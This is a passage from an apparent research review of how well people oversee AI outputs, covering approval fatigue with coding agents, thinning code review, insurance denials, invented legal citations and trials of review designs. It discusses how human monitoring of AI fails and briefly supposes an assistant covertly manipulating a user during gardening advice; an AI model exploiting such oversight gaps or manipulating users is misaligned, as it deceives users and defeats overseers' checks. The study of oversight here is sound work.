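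The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was promoting an automated check that replaces the prompts. The check blocked 89% of the same commands. The developer Simon Willison accepts that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that the check is better than constant approvals, but points out that it would still have let 11% through. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the testers or the check would have stopped a safe one.

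The 97% also excludes everything that users had already chosen not to review. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Users who find the prompts tedious may therefore not appear in the approval log at all.

Experienced users rely less on approving each step. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, user interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent, typically about 45 seconds. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have switched to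 active monitoring and step in when something goes wrong.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is less favourable, saying that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The reasons for interrupting give that view some support. Anthropic found that 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns. People who dislike the tool presumably stop using it long before their 750th session, so some of the difference between new and experienced users may be due to who keeps using it. Interrupting also works only if the user is watching and the agent hasn't yet done something irreversible.

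Users intervene much more often once they can see a result. *SWE-chat* (2026), which analyses real coding sessions, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts, usually by asking for a correction once the agent had finished. This suggests that users don't simply accept whatever the agent produces. But people can push back only against faults they notice, and most participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment saw no sign of the hidden defects.

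### Code review when output doubles

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by how many pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer got merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records to follow 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

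Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate is that adopting and using AI tools multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5, and they can't say how much of the remaining increase AI caused. Whatever the cause, each reviewer's load roughly doubled, because the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

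The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Applying those shares to the larger volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests the company had handled before:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
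| Nobody reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, so they hadn't stopped reviewing. But the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. AI reviewers checked many of those changes, and their share of all pull requests checked rose from 19% to about 84% by the end. An approval without comment is ambiguous, since the reviewer may have read the change closely and found nothing to say.

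Reviewers weren't more lenient towards AI-written code. He et al. compared changes labelled as AI-authored with other changes by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-authored changes were about as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. The thinner review therefore seems to result more from volume and company policy, which affected all code, than from special trust in the AI.

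The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly. The lost human review may have been catching few serious faults, or the AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. Reversals may also be a poor measure of quality, because developers can repair a fault without undoing the change that caused it, and some faults stay hidden for months. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, and warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests in general, but the records don't show whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones from the AI.

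*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined how often people reviewed pull requests in leading open-source AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of those written without AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat AI-assisted code. People reviewed fewer than 30% of pull requests from accounts that submit code from fleets of agents.

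Reviewers can also put more work into the AI-written code they do examine. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. He et al. found no such difference at their company. The same paper cites research in which many AI-generated pull requests got no review, so an average of reviewed changes alone would overstate the protection review provides.

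*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which draws on interviews with 24 developers who have heavy review loads, reports that the growing volume of code to review can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Some organisations no longer expect people to keep up. The software company StrongDM, for example, tells its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

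### Amazon's case against repeated approvals

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argues that people can't reliably police agents by approving one action after another. He told The Register that they start out doing a good job, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (The Next Web, *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*). He compares them to hospital nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but become less disciplined after weeks of false alarms, until they miss a real emergency.

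Brandwine relies on experience and analogy and gives no measurements. However, the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment matches the pattern he describes, and it occurred within single sessions. The rarity of real errors would have the same effect on reviewers even if they never got tired.

Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, makes a similar argument in *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*. It adds that an organisation that requires approval for every action shifts liability to people it has set up to fail. AWS recommends saving human approval for actions with serious consequences, such as changing important production data or moving money.

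AWS also advises organisations to record what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened, which would supply much of what ordinary approval logs lack. When the records show "sustained alignment", AWS says, the organisation can let the agent act first and review it afterwards. This could go wrong if the organisation looks mostly at how often the reviewer agrees with the agent. Reflexive approval produces almost perfect agreement, so the least attentive reviewers would make the agent seem most ready for more freedom. Recording outcomes helps only if somebody checks them for harm that the reviewer missed.

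AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* recommends human approval for most pull requests, though it calls review a secondary control and warns of "consent fatigue". Amazon also added reviews by senior engineers after a series of incidents linked to AI-assisted changes, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. The company said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that it happened because an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. On that account, the code was not at fault, and the engineer had accepted the agent's answer without checking its source. A senior reviewer would help only by questioning the advice as well as the change.

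These positions are compatible if the extra reviews are few and the reviewers have time for them. AWS has a commercial interest in the alternative because it sells tools that restrict what agents can do.

### Judges who override risk scores

Bail is one of the few areas where researchers have assessed whether overrides were correct in real cases. A judge sees an algorithm's estimate of the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit another offence, then decides whether to release them before trial. Overrides are hard to assess because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released.

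In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated how detained defendants would have behaved if released. They could do this because cases reached judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants but released different shares of them. They could then compare a judge's overrides with what the algorithm would have achieved.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and seemed more likely to use relevant information it lacked and less likely to overreact to striking events.

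A court that looked only at how often judges disagreed with the algorithm could not tell which of them outperformed it. The analysis evaluates overrides mainly by whether they predict misconduct, and a judge may properly consider other things, such as the harm that detention would do to a defendant's family. But that would not explain why some judges outperformed the algorithm at predicting misconduct.

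### Insurance denials signed in seconds

In 2023 ProPublica reported that the American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to reject claims. The system compared each test or treatment with a list of diagnoses Cigna would pay for, and set aside claims that didn't match. A company doctor then signed the denials, often in batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

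At 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 reviews took about 100 hours. No doctor could have read a patient's file in that time, so the time record is enough to show that individual medical review did not take place. It doesn't show how many denials were wrong, and PxDx, a fairly simple matching program, may have been right about most of the claims it flagged. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account, saying that the system sped up payment for routine services and that the checks happened after patients had received care.

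Appeals would not reveal the error rate either. When Cigna considered adding one test to the system, it expected that only about 5% of the people it denied would appeal. If half of all denials were wrong and half of the appeals succeeded, the company would reverse 2.5% of its denials, which is one-twentieth of the error rate.

In 2023, patients sued Cigna in federal court in California. The judge dismissed some of their claims in 2025 and allowed others to proceed. The decision did not settle whether the reviews were lawful.

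### Errors that reached the public

Lawyers have a professional duty to check what they file, but courts keep finding citations to cases that don't exist. In an early example from New York, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research and then tried to check the cases by asking the same tool that had made them up whether they were real. The answer was yes, and in 2023 the judge fined the lawyers involved and their firm $5,000.

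The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by an AI. It had passed 500 cases by November 2025. Many involve people who represented themselves and may have lacked both the training and the access to legal databases needed to check a citation.

Professional review at the consultancy Deloitte failed in a similar way. In 2025 the firm delivered a report costing about A$440,000 to the Australian government on a system of penalties for welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to publications that didn't exist, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a language model, and agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee. The department said that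 the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

These cases show that wrong outputs can get past everyone who was supposed to check them. They include only the errors that reviewers missed, not the number they caught. Five hundred filings with invented citations might be what remained of 1,000 if lawyers caught half, or of 50,000 if they caught 99%. The count can also rise even if lawyers are checking more carefully, because more people use AI or because judges and opponents have learned to look for invented citations.

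Errors that are easy to prove are also overrepresented in public cases. Anyone with access to a legal database can show that a judgment doesn't exist, but a weak argument or a badly chosen assumption may never cause a scandal. Rudge happened to know the field. A report with sound references and a faulty analysis might have remained on the department's website.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

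Reviewers might become worse at catching errors after years of relying on AI. The most widely discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now highlight possible growths on the screen.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that began using AI in colonoscopies. They compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. All 19 doctors were experienced, so the drop was not due to beginners failing to learn.

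The cause is uncertain because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use the software, and the patients before and after may have differed. The number of examinations also nearly doubled in the second period, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. In that period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with the software, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first period. Loss of skill alone would not easily explain that, since the software was helping them, but a change in patients or workload could lower detection both with and without the software.

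Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. Doctors might instead have become less vigilant when the software was off, which would probably be easier to reverse. The study can't separate these explanations. Even so, a six-point fall would matter for review, because a doctor who finds fewer growths unaided will also catch fewer of those the software misses.

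The evidence is firmer for people who are still learning. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and it did not make them significantly faster on average. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who use agents for unfamiliar tasks may never acquire the knowledge they need to take over when the agent fails. An organisation that trains its junior staff with AI could run short of competent reviewers even if its senior staff keep their skills.

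Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, so if worn-out overseers approve poor work, later models trained on their approvals could produce more of it.

Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore" and that researchers are losing the ability and the will to take ownership of work done by models. This is one person's impression, but he is well placed to judge the models' output. More training would address the loss of ability but not the loss of will.

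### What workers say about checking

Surveys can reach workplaces that publish no records. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. This figure doesn't measure how often they did so. Someone who once accepted a suggested email subject line and someone who never reads anything the model writes could both truthfully answer yes.

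Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, studied a tool for reviewing research literature that requires its user to approve the search strategy, the selection of papers and the final report. After about 15 minutes with it, 35% of 63 participants rated their trust in its summaries without further human checking at four or five out of five. Those who expected the tool to save them more time tended to report more of this trust. This is understandable, because they would lose much of the time saved if they had to read the original papers.

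The survey recorded attitudes, and nobody tested whether the trusting participants checked less. The average rating was close to the middle of the scale, and some participants asked for stronger manual checks and clearer links to the evidence. Still, the results suggest that many users are willing to press a compulsory approval button without verifying anything.

rawveg's *Botsitting* describes a survey of 6,000 office workers by Glean, which sells workplace AI tools. The workers estimated that AI saved them 11 hours a week and that they spent 6.4 hours a week giving it context, supervising it, and fixing its mistakes. The survey doesn't separate checking from the other tasks, so the 6.4 hours could include a lot of careful review or mostly repeated attempts to get a usable answer. People are also poor judges of how they spend their time, and neither figure shows how many errors the workers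 found.

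## Trials of what reviewers see and when they see it

Researchers can test whether a different screen or procedure would improve review by giving similar reviewers the same outputs and varying only what the reviewers see or when they see it. Such a trial is most useful when it reports the correction rate and the damage rate separately, because a new design may raise or lower both.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

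In judge-first review, the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the AI's answer. A reviewer who sees the answer first may start from it and adjust too little (anchoring), or look mainly for signs that it is right (confirmation bias). Judging first avoids both and gives the reviewer something to compare the AI's answer with. A radiologist who has already marked a tumour will notice if the software has not, so judging first could prevent errors of omission.

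Judging first could also be a disadvantage when the AI is right, because people may stick to the answer they have already written down. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite research in which diagnostic suggestions made physicians more accurate if they came before the physician had a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards.

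Judge-first review is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think for themselves before they can accept an easy answer. *To Trust or to Think*, an influential 2021 paper by the computer scientists Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, tested three forms of it. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation immediately, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A 2022 editorial, *Artificial intelligence in human physiology*, advised physicians to interpret a test themselves before looking at the AI's interpretation.

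Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested judge-first review with an AI that gradually failed. They asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before hearing each sound. The other half classified each sound first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

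All the participants read beforehand that the AI was 96% accurate in validation tests. But the researchers had chosen its answers, which were right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the picture shown with each sound also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that the system was malfunctioning.

Judging first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, the physicians who judged first got 52.1% right and those who saw the AI's answer first got 64.6%. Each sound had only two possible labels, so these percentages are also correction rates. The difference between the groups changed significantly over the four blocks. But each group had only 24 people, whose scores varied widely, so the 12.5-point gap in the last block has a margin of error of about 14 points.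 The trial is better evidence that judging first didn't help than that it did harm.

The trial doesn't report damage rates, but the totals imply a minimum for the first block. The AI was right on 90% of those sounds and the physicians in the two groups together were right on 81.5%, so they must have rejected at least 9.5% of the AI's right answers.

### Why the first judgement didn't help

The trial largely rules out the possibility that the physicians couldn't classify heart sounds without help, which would have made their first judgements worthless. The judge-first group's first answers were about equally accurate throughout, and in each of the last three blocks they were more accurate than the answers physicians gave with the AI. In the last block, a first answer was right exactly when it disagreed with the AI, so the accuracy lost between the first and final answers came from physicians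 who had the right answer and gave it up.

Giving up their own answers was reasonable given what the physicians knew. If a physician is right 75% of the time, believes the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes their mistakes are independent, the physician should expect the AI to be right in about eight out of nine disagreements. The physicians' confidence in their first answers fell during the experiment, although those answers did not get worse. They apparently took the growing number of disagreements as a sign that they were doing badly, and didn't suspect the AI enough. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

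Counting the disagreements could have exposed the failure. With the accuracies in that example, the physician and the AI should disagree on about three sounds in ten. If the AI is always wrong, they will disagree on every sound the physician gets right, which is seven to eight in ten. Judge-first review makes this count easy because it records both answers, so a hospital could use it to monitor the system even if it doesn't improve individual diagnoses. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed to notice malfunctions than physicians treating patients under time pressure.

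The method might do better under other conditions. The AI failed unusually quickly, and the 96% figure gave physicians a strong reason to trust it. Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, although experience didn't affect the results. Results also vary across other experiments in which people judged first. Rosbach and colleagues' pathology participants seldom gave up a correct estimate after wrong advice, while the analysts in Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial usually switched to the agent's answer when it disagreed with theirs. How readily people abandon a first judgement probably depends on how sure they are of it and how much authority they think the AI has.

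### Evidence without a verdict

If reviewers abandon correct answers when they see the AI's verdict, a designer could show them only the evidence. Reviewers would then not have to search for it but would still reach their own conclusions. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Online raters judged whether sentences written by the company's Gemini model were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker had already split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and reached a verdict. The researchers compared nine ways of showing this material against a condition with no AI help, with about 72 raters in each.

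They focused on 280 sentences where the fact-checker had low confidence and was only 60.5% accurate. Each final rating counted as "accurate" or "inaccurate", so the correction and damage rates compare it with the fact-checker's verdict, even for raters who never saw the verdict. The 45% in the table is estimated from the other results.

| What raters saw | Correction rate | Damage rate | Raters' accuracy |
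|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 61.5% | 28.7% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 64.0% | 20.7% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | about 45% | 14% | 69.8% |

The quotations lowered the damage rate by eight points without lowering the correction rate. Adding the reasoning and verdicts lowered the damage rate further but left the correction rate about 16 points lower than with no AI help. Of the nine designs, only the one that showed quotations without reasoning or a verdict made raters significantly more accurate overall.

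Raters also over-relied on the fact-checker when they saw its verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning. When they saw the verdict alone, they did somewhat worse than unaided raters on the cases it got wrong, but the difference could have been due to chance. Search results without selected quotations made almost no difference, so it seems the AI helped by picking out the relevant passages. Raters therefore still depended on the AI's selection. If it had left out the one passage that contradicted a claim, a careful rater might have approved the sentence anyway.

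The researchers also tried showing raters a full case that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not, a kind of design AI safety researchers call debate. Raters stopped over-relying on the AI but also stopped benefiting from it. They did about as well as unaided raters whether the fact-checker's own verdict was right or wrong, and their overall accuracy was 64.9%. They may have ignored the arguments, since this design had twice as much text as the next longest. The researchers had also not trained the model to argue for both sides, so a better version might help more.

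In a later round, when raters from the same pool had more experience, the quotations made no significant difference to accuracy on these sentences, which was 74.1% without assistance. Practised raters may have been able to find the evidence themselves. Showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence score, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. An organisation that tests a design on new reviewers may therefore need to retest it once they have had some practice.

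Paying raters for accuracy didn't solve the problem. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for at least 80% accuracy. On cases the fact-checker got wrong, those who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than raters with the same bonus and no AI help. This is consistent with the weak effects of pay without feedback in the experiments with the public.

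### Offering more than one answer

A designer can also let the reviewer choose among several possible conclusions, instead of hiding the AI's conclusion. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried this with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on 122 questions for which the model's confidence was low. Some questions tested reading comprehension or advanced science, and others were about whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The model gave its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, and online raters could choose one or give a different answer.

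| Raters | Correction rate | Damage rate | Raters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 19.3% | 56.5% | 28.4% |
| With two candidate answers | 24.6% | 39.1% | 38.3% |

The raters improved mainly on questions that the model had answered correctly. The small rise in the correction rate could have been due to chance. The model alone got 37.7% right, and raters who saw its two candidate answers did only 0.6 points better, although more than 60% of the model's answers needed correcting.

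When the model was wrong, raters adopted its suggestions 61% of the time. About a fifth of those answers were right, presumably because the second candidate was correct. Raters who rejected the suggestions did only slightly better, with 28.9% right, so deference was only part of the problem.

This may explain why Jain and colleagues' raters benefited from a change of display and Xu and colleagues' raters gained so little on the model's errors. Without help, Jain and colleagues' raters could recognise 61.5% of the fact-checker's wrong verdicts. Xu and colleagues' raters could answer only 19.3% of the questions that GPT-5-mini got wrong, so they had few right answers to abandon after seeing the AI's. Shi and colleagues' raters had more right answers to lose, and their correction rate fell sharply when they saw three candidates.

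When Xu and colleagues also examined individual questions, they found that the candidates helped most when they made an answer easier to check, for example by giving raters a specific idea to look for in a long text. On tedious questions, a wrong candidate could lead raters to accept it instead of working through the problem. Raters tended to fix on the first candidate and discount the second even when the second was correct. Shuffling the candidates may not be enough to prevent this, because Shi and colleagues randomized the order of theirs and raters still seldom chose a correct alternative.

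The researchers also tried dividing each question into parts and asking raters to answer the parts on which the model was unsure. This avoided steering raters towards one final answer, but it didn't raise accuracy overall. It failed completely on the questions about suspicious behaviour because the model divided up the topic of the conversation instead of the question. If an AI assistant gave gardening advice while trying to manipulate the user, for instance, raters might get questions about gardening and answer them all correctly without ever looking for manipulation.

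### Explanations

An explanation should help a reviewer judge an answer, because a faulty argument may be easier to recognise than a faulty conclusion. A fluent explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Spitzer and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 101 radiologists in the United States, comparing three formats of output from OpenAI's GPT-4 with a control group that had no AI help. Each radiologist typed a diagnosis for 20 published cases after reading a short description and looking at the images.

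The first format gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second listed the five most likely diagnoses in order, with a short justification for each. The third reasoned step by step to a single diagnosis. For the second format, the table counts only the first diagnosis listed. Some results are ranges because they depended on whether the explanation was correct.

| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists who followed a wrong diagnosis | Radiologists who rejected a right diagnosis | Gain over radiologists without AI |
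|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 25–31% | 10–19% | 5.0 points |
| List of five | 65% | 63–80% | 12–25% | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | 6–9% | 12.2 points |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise errors. The comparison with the list supports this, but the comparison with the diagnosis alone does not, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis. The radiologists who saw the reasoning did better mostly because they rejected fewer correct diagnoses and because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step.

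The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from the model's accuracy. When they adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the reasoning still had an advantage. The advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases that the model got either right or wrong in every format. This second analysis left out the cases where the formats differed most, so it may have missed a real effect.

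Radiologists typed their own diagnoses, so they could reject a wrong suggestion and still give a wrong answer. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists. With step-by-step reasoning, it got 20% of the cases wrong. Radiologists replaced at most 9% of its right answers with wrong ones, which lowered their accuracy by up to about seven percentage points. They rejected 70% of its wrong answers but must have corrected fewer than about 37% of them, because they still ended up less accurate than GPT-4. In roughly half or more of those rejections, they replaced one wrong diagnosis with another.

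The list of five diagnoses produced the most deference to wrong answers, which is surprising because physicians often consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list looks complete, so physicians stop thinking of other possibilities. They add that the format might suit a more accurate model. If the right diagnosis is almost always on the list, the reviewer loses little by not looking beyond it.

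### Confidence scores, warnings and nudges

A confidence score gives reviewers an estimate of how likely the AI is to be right. The scores from Jain and colleagues' fact-checker were fairly accurate, in that verdicts with higher scores were generally right more often. But raters who saw both the verdict and the score still over-relied on the verdict.

Even an accurate score can leave the hardest part of the decision to the reviewer. If a model gives 100 answers a score of 60%, about 40 will be wrong, but the reviewer still has to work out which. Jain and colleagues analysed only sentences with scores of 62% or less, so the scores could do little to help raters tell right verdicts from wrong ones. The low scores could have made them more cautious in general, but raters would then have rejected some right verdicts too.

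General warnings have the same weakness because they apply equally to right and wrong answers. Jain and colleagues told raters who received AI help that the fact-checker was still learning and that raters should be critical of it. The screen repeated that its output could be misleading. Raters still over-relied on its verdicts. Every group with AI help saw these warnings, so the trial can't show whether raters would have deferred more without them.

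A warning that changes from case to case could direct attention to the answers most likely to be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians who had training in AI. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw two nudges, which are cues that influence a decision without restricting it. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The second was an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown with a coloured traffic light. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging ratings from three language models of different families.

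The nudges raised physicians' diagnostic reasoning scores by 7.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If all of the improvement came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points. But the 7.6-point gain is an average across sound and flawed recommendations, so it doesn't give a correction rate or a damage rate. Some of the improvement could have come from physicians following good advice more readily when they saw a favourable rating.

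In Qazi and colleagues' earlier trial, planted errors lowered physicians' scores by 14.0 points. If the errors in the new trial were about as harmful, the nudges recovered roughly half the loss. The comparison is rough because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different participants.

The traffic light reminded physicians to pay attention and also gave them a second opinion from other models. Its usefulness depends on whether those models detect the error. They may detect a planted error easily but miss an ordinary one, since different models tend to make similar mistakes, as Shi and colleagues found. If all the models share an error, a favourable rating could make a physician more likely to accept it.

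The benchmark figure could also mislead. The physicians in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment saw a similar figure, 96%, which was badly wrong by the end. An organisation that shows reviewers an accuracy figure therefore needs to keep checking it on its own cases. The nudge trial tested the two cues together, so we can't tell whether the benchmark figure had any effect.

### A worked comparison of two designs

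Jain and colleagues' results make it possible to compare the quotations alone with the fuller display that added reasoning and verdicts. With the AI's own accuracy at 0.605 for the 280 sentences, the formula for the gain from review, (1 − p)c − pd, gives:

- Quotations alone: 0.395 × 0.640 − 0.605 × 0.207 = 0.128, a gain of 12.8 points.
- Quotations, reasoning and verdicts: 0.395 × 0.45 − 0.605 × 0.14 = 0.093, a gain of 9.3 points.

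The quotations alone were therefore better by about 3.5 points. The next table shows what would happen if the AI were more accurate and both pairs of rates stayed the same.

| AI's own accuracy | After review with quotations alone | After review with reasoning and verdicts too |
|---|---|---|
| 60.5% (measured) | 73.3% | 69.8% |
| 74% | 75.3% | 75.3% |
| 80% | 76.2% | 77.8% |
| 90% | 77.8% | 81.9% |

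Once the AI is right more than about 74% of the time, reviewers do better with the fuller display than with the quotations alone, because deferring becomes more useful as the AI improves. But this advantage is small in practice, since above about 76% reviewers do worse than the AI alone with either design. With a 90% accurate AI, the fuller display just lowers accuracy by less than the quotations do.

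The answer changes if missed errors are more serious than errors that reviewers introduce. If a missed error is ten times as bad as an introduced one, showing the quotations alone is the better design until the AI is nearly 97% accurate. Above about that level, neither design is worthwhile. A company checking medical claims might therefore prefer the quotations alone, while one checking film trivia might prefer the fuller display or no review.

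In practice, the rates would change, because reviewers would find many of the easier sentences obvious and would probably treat a more reliable AI differently. Jain and colleagues found that some other displays outperformed the quotations on sentences where the fact-checker was more confident. This fits the direction of the calculation, though not necessarily the exact crossover at 74%.

### Time and user acceptance

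Every form of AI help in Jain and colleagues' trial made raters slower than working unaided. Raters took longest when they saw only search results, perhaps because they had to read through them without guidance. In a follow-up experiment, raters with the selected quotations completed 14.8 sentences an hour. At that speed, reviewing 1,000 sentences like those in the worked comparison would take about 68 hours and produce 128 more right answers than the AI alone, or about 32 minutes of work for each additional right answer.

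Judge-first review takes longer because the reviewer has to decide before seeing the AI's answer and then reconsider that decision. Schlicker and colleagues think it may help physicians keep their diagnostic skills, which could justify some of the extra time even if accuracy doesn't improve immediately. Their experiment lasted only one session, so it couldn't test this.

Users' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a design. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study found the three formats about equally helpful but were most accurate with step-by-step reasoning. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study disliked the designs that most reduced over-reliance. Unpopular designs may also work less well outside an experiment, where people can find ways around them. For example, a reviewer in a hurry could enter any first judgement just to see the AI's answer.

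## Trials of which outputs go to a person

Besides changing the screen, an organisation can change which outputs reviewers check. The bank's staff in the earlier example lowered the accuracy of a model that was right 90% of the time, but they would have improved on one that was right 70% of the time. Most models are much more accurate on some outputs than on others, so the same staff might raise accuracy if they saw only the outputs where the model is weak.

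### Routing and the best possible router

A good routing rule sends a person only the outputs on which the person is more likely to be right than the model. The break-even formula applies to each group of outputs separately, using the model's accuracy and the reviewer's correction and damage rates on that group. Such a rule is hard to design because it has to route outputs before anyone knows which answers are right.

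The best possible router picks the right answer whenever the model or the person has it, so its accuracy is the model's accuracy plus the share of items that only the person gets right. In Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet was right on 65.3% of questions and only the raters were right on another 12.7%, so the best possible router would reach 78.0%. On the questions set aside for testing, the best possible accuracy was 78% to 79% for a model paired with people, but only 74.9% for Sonnet paired with Gemini.

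This ceiling can overstate the possible gain from routing because it includes lucky guesses. If every question had two possible answers, a person who flipped a coin would be right on half of Sonnet's mistakes, and a perfect router choosing between the two would score about 83%. No real router could use those guesses, since nothing distinguishes the lucky ones. The ceiling is the most that routing could gain, and only a trial can show how much of that gain a real rule achieves.

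### A case where the model's confidence was a good guide

Jain and colleagues used their fact-checker's confidence to decide which sentences would get a human verdict. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences, discarded badly formed outputs, and took the most common verdict among the rest. They measured confidence as the share of those remaining outputs that gave that verdict. Where confidence was 62% or lower, they used the majority verdict of several human raters instead.

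| Who decides | Sentences that people rate | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 1,918 | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 0 | 87.7% |
| Routing, with unaided raters | 280 | 89.3% |
| Routing, with raters who see selected quotations | 280 | 91.3% |

Replacing all of the AI's verdicts with people's would have lowered accuracy by seven points, but replacing only the 15% in which the AI was least confident raised it by 1.6 points. This is because the AI was right on only 60.5% of those sentences, while the raters' majority vote was right on 71.3%. In a second round, Jain and colleagues found that single unaided raters were also more accurate than the AI on these sentences, at 69.3% against about 60%. (Their separate results for right and wrong verdicts imply the slightly lower 67.3% given earlier.)

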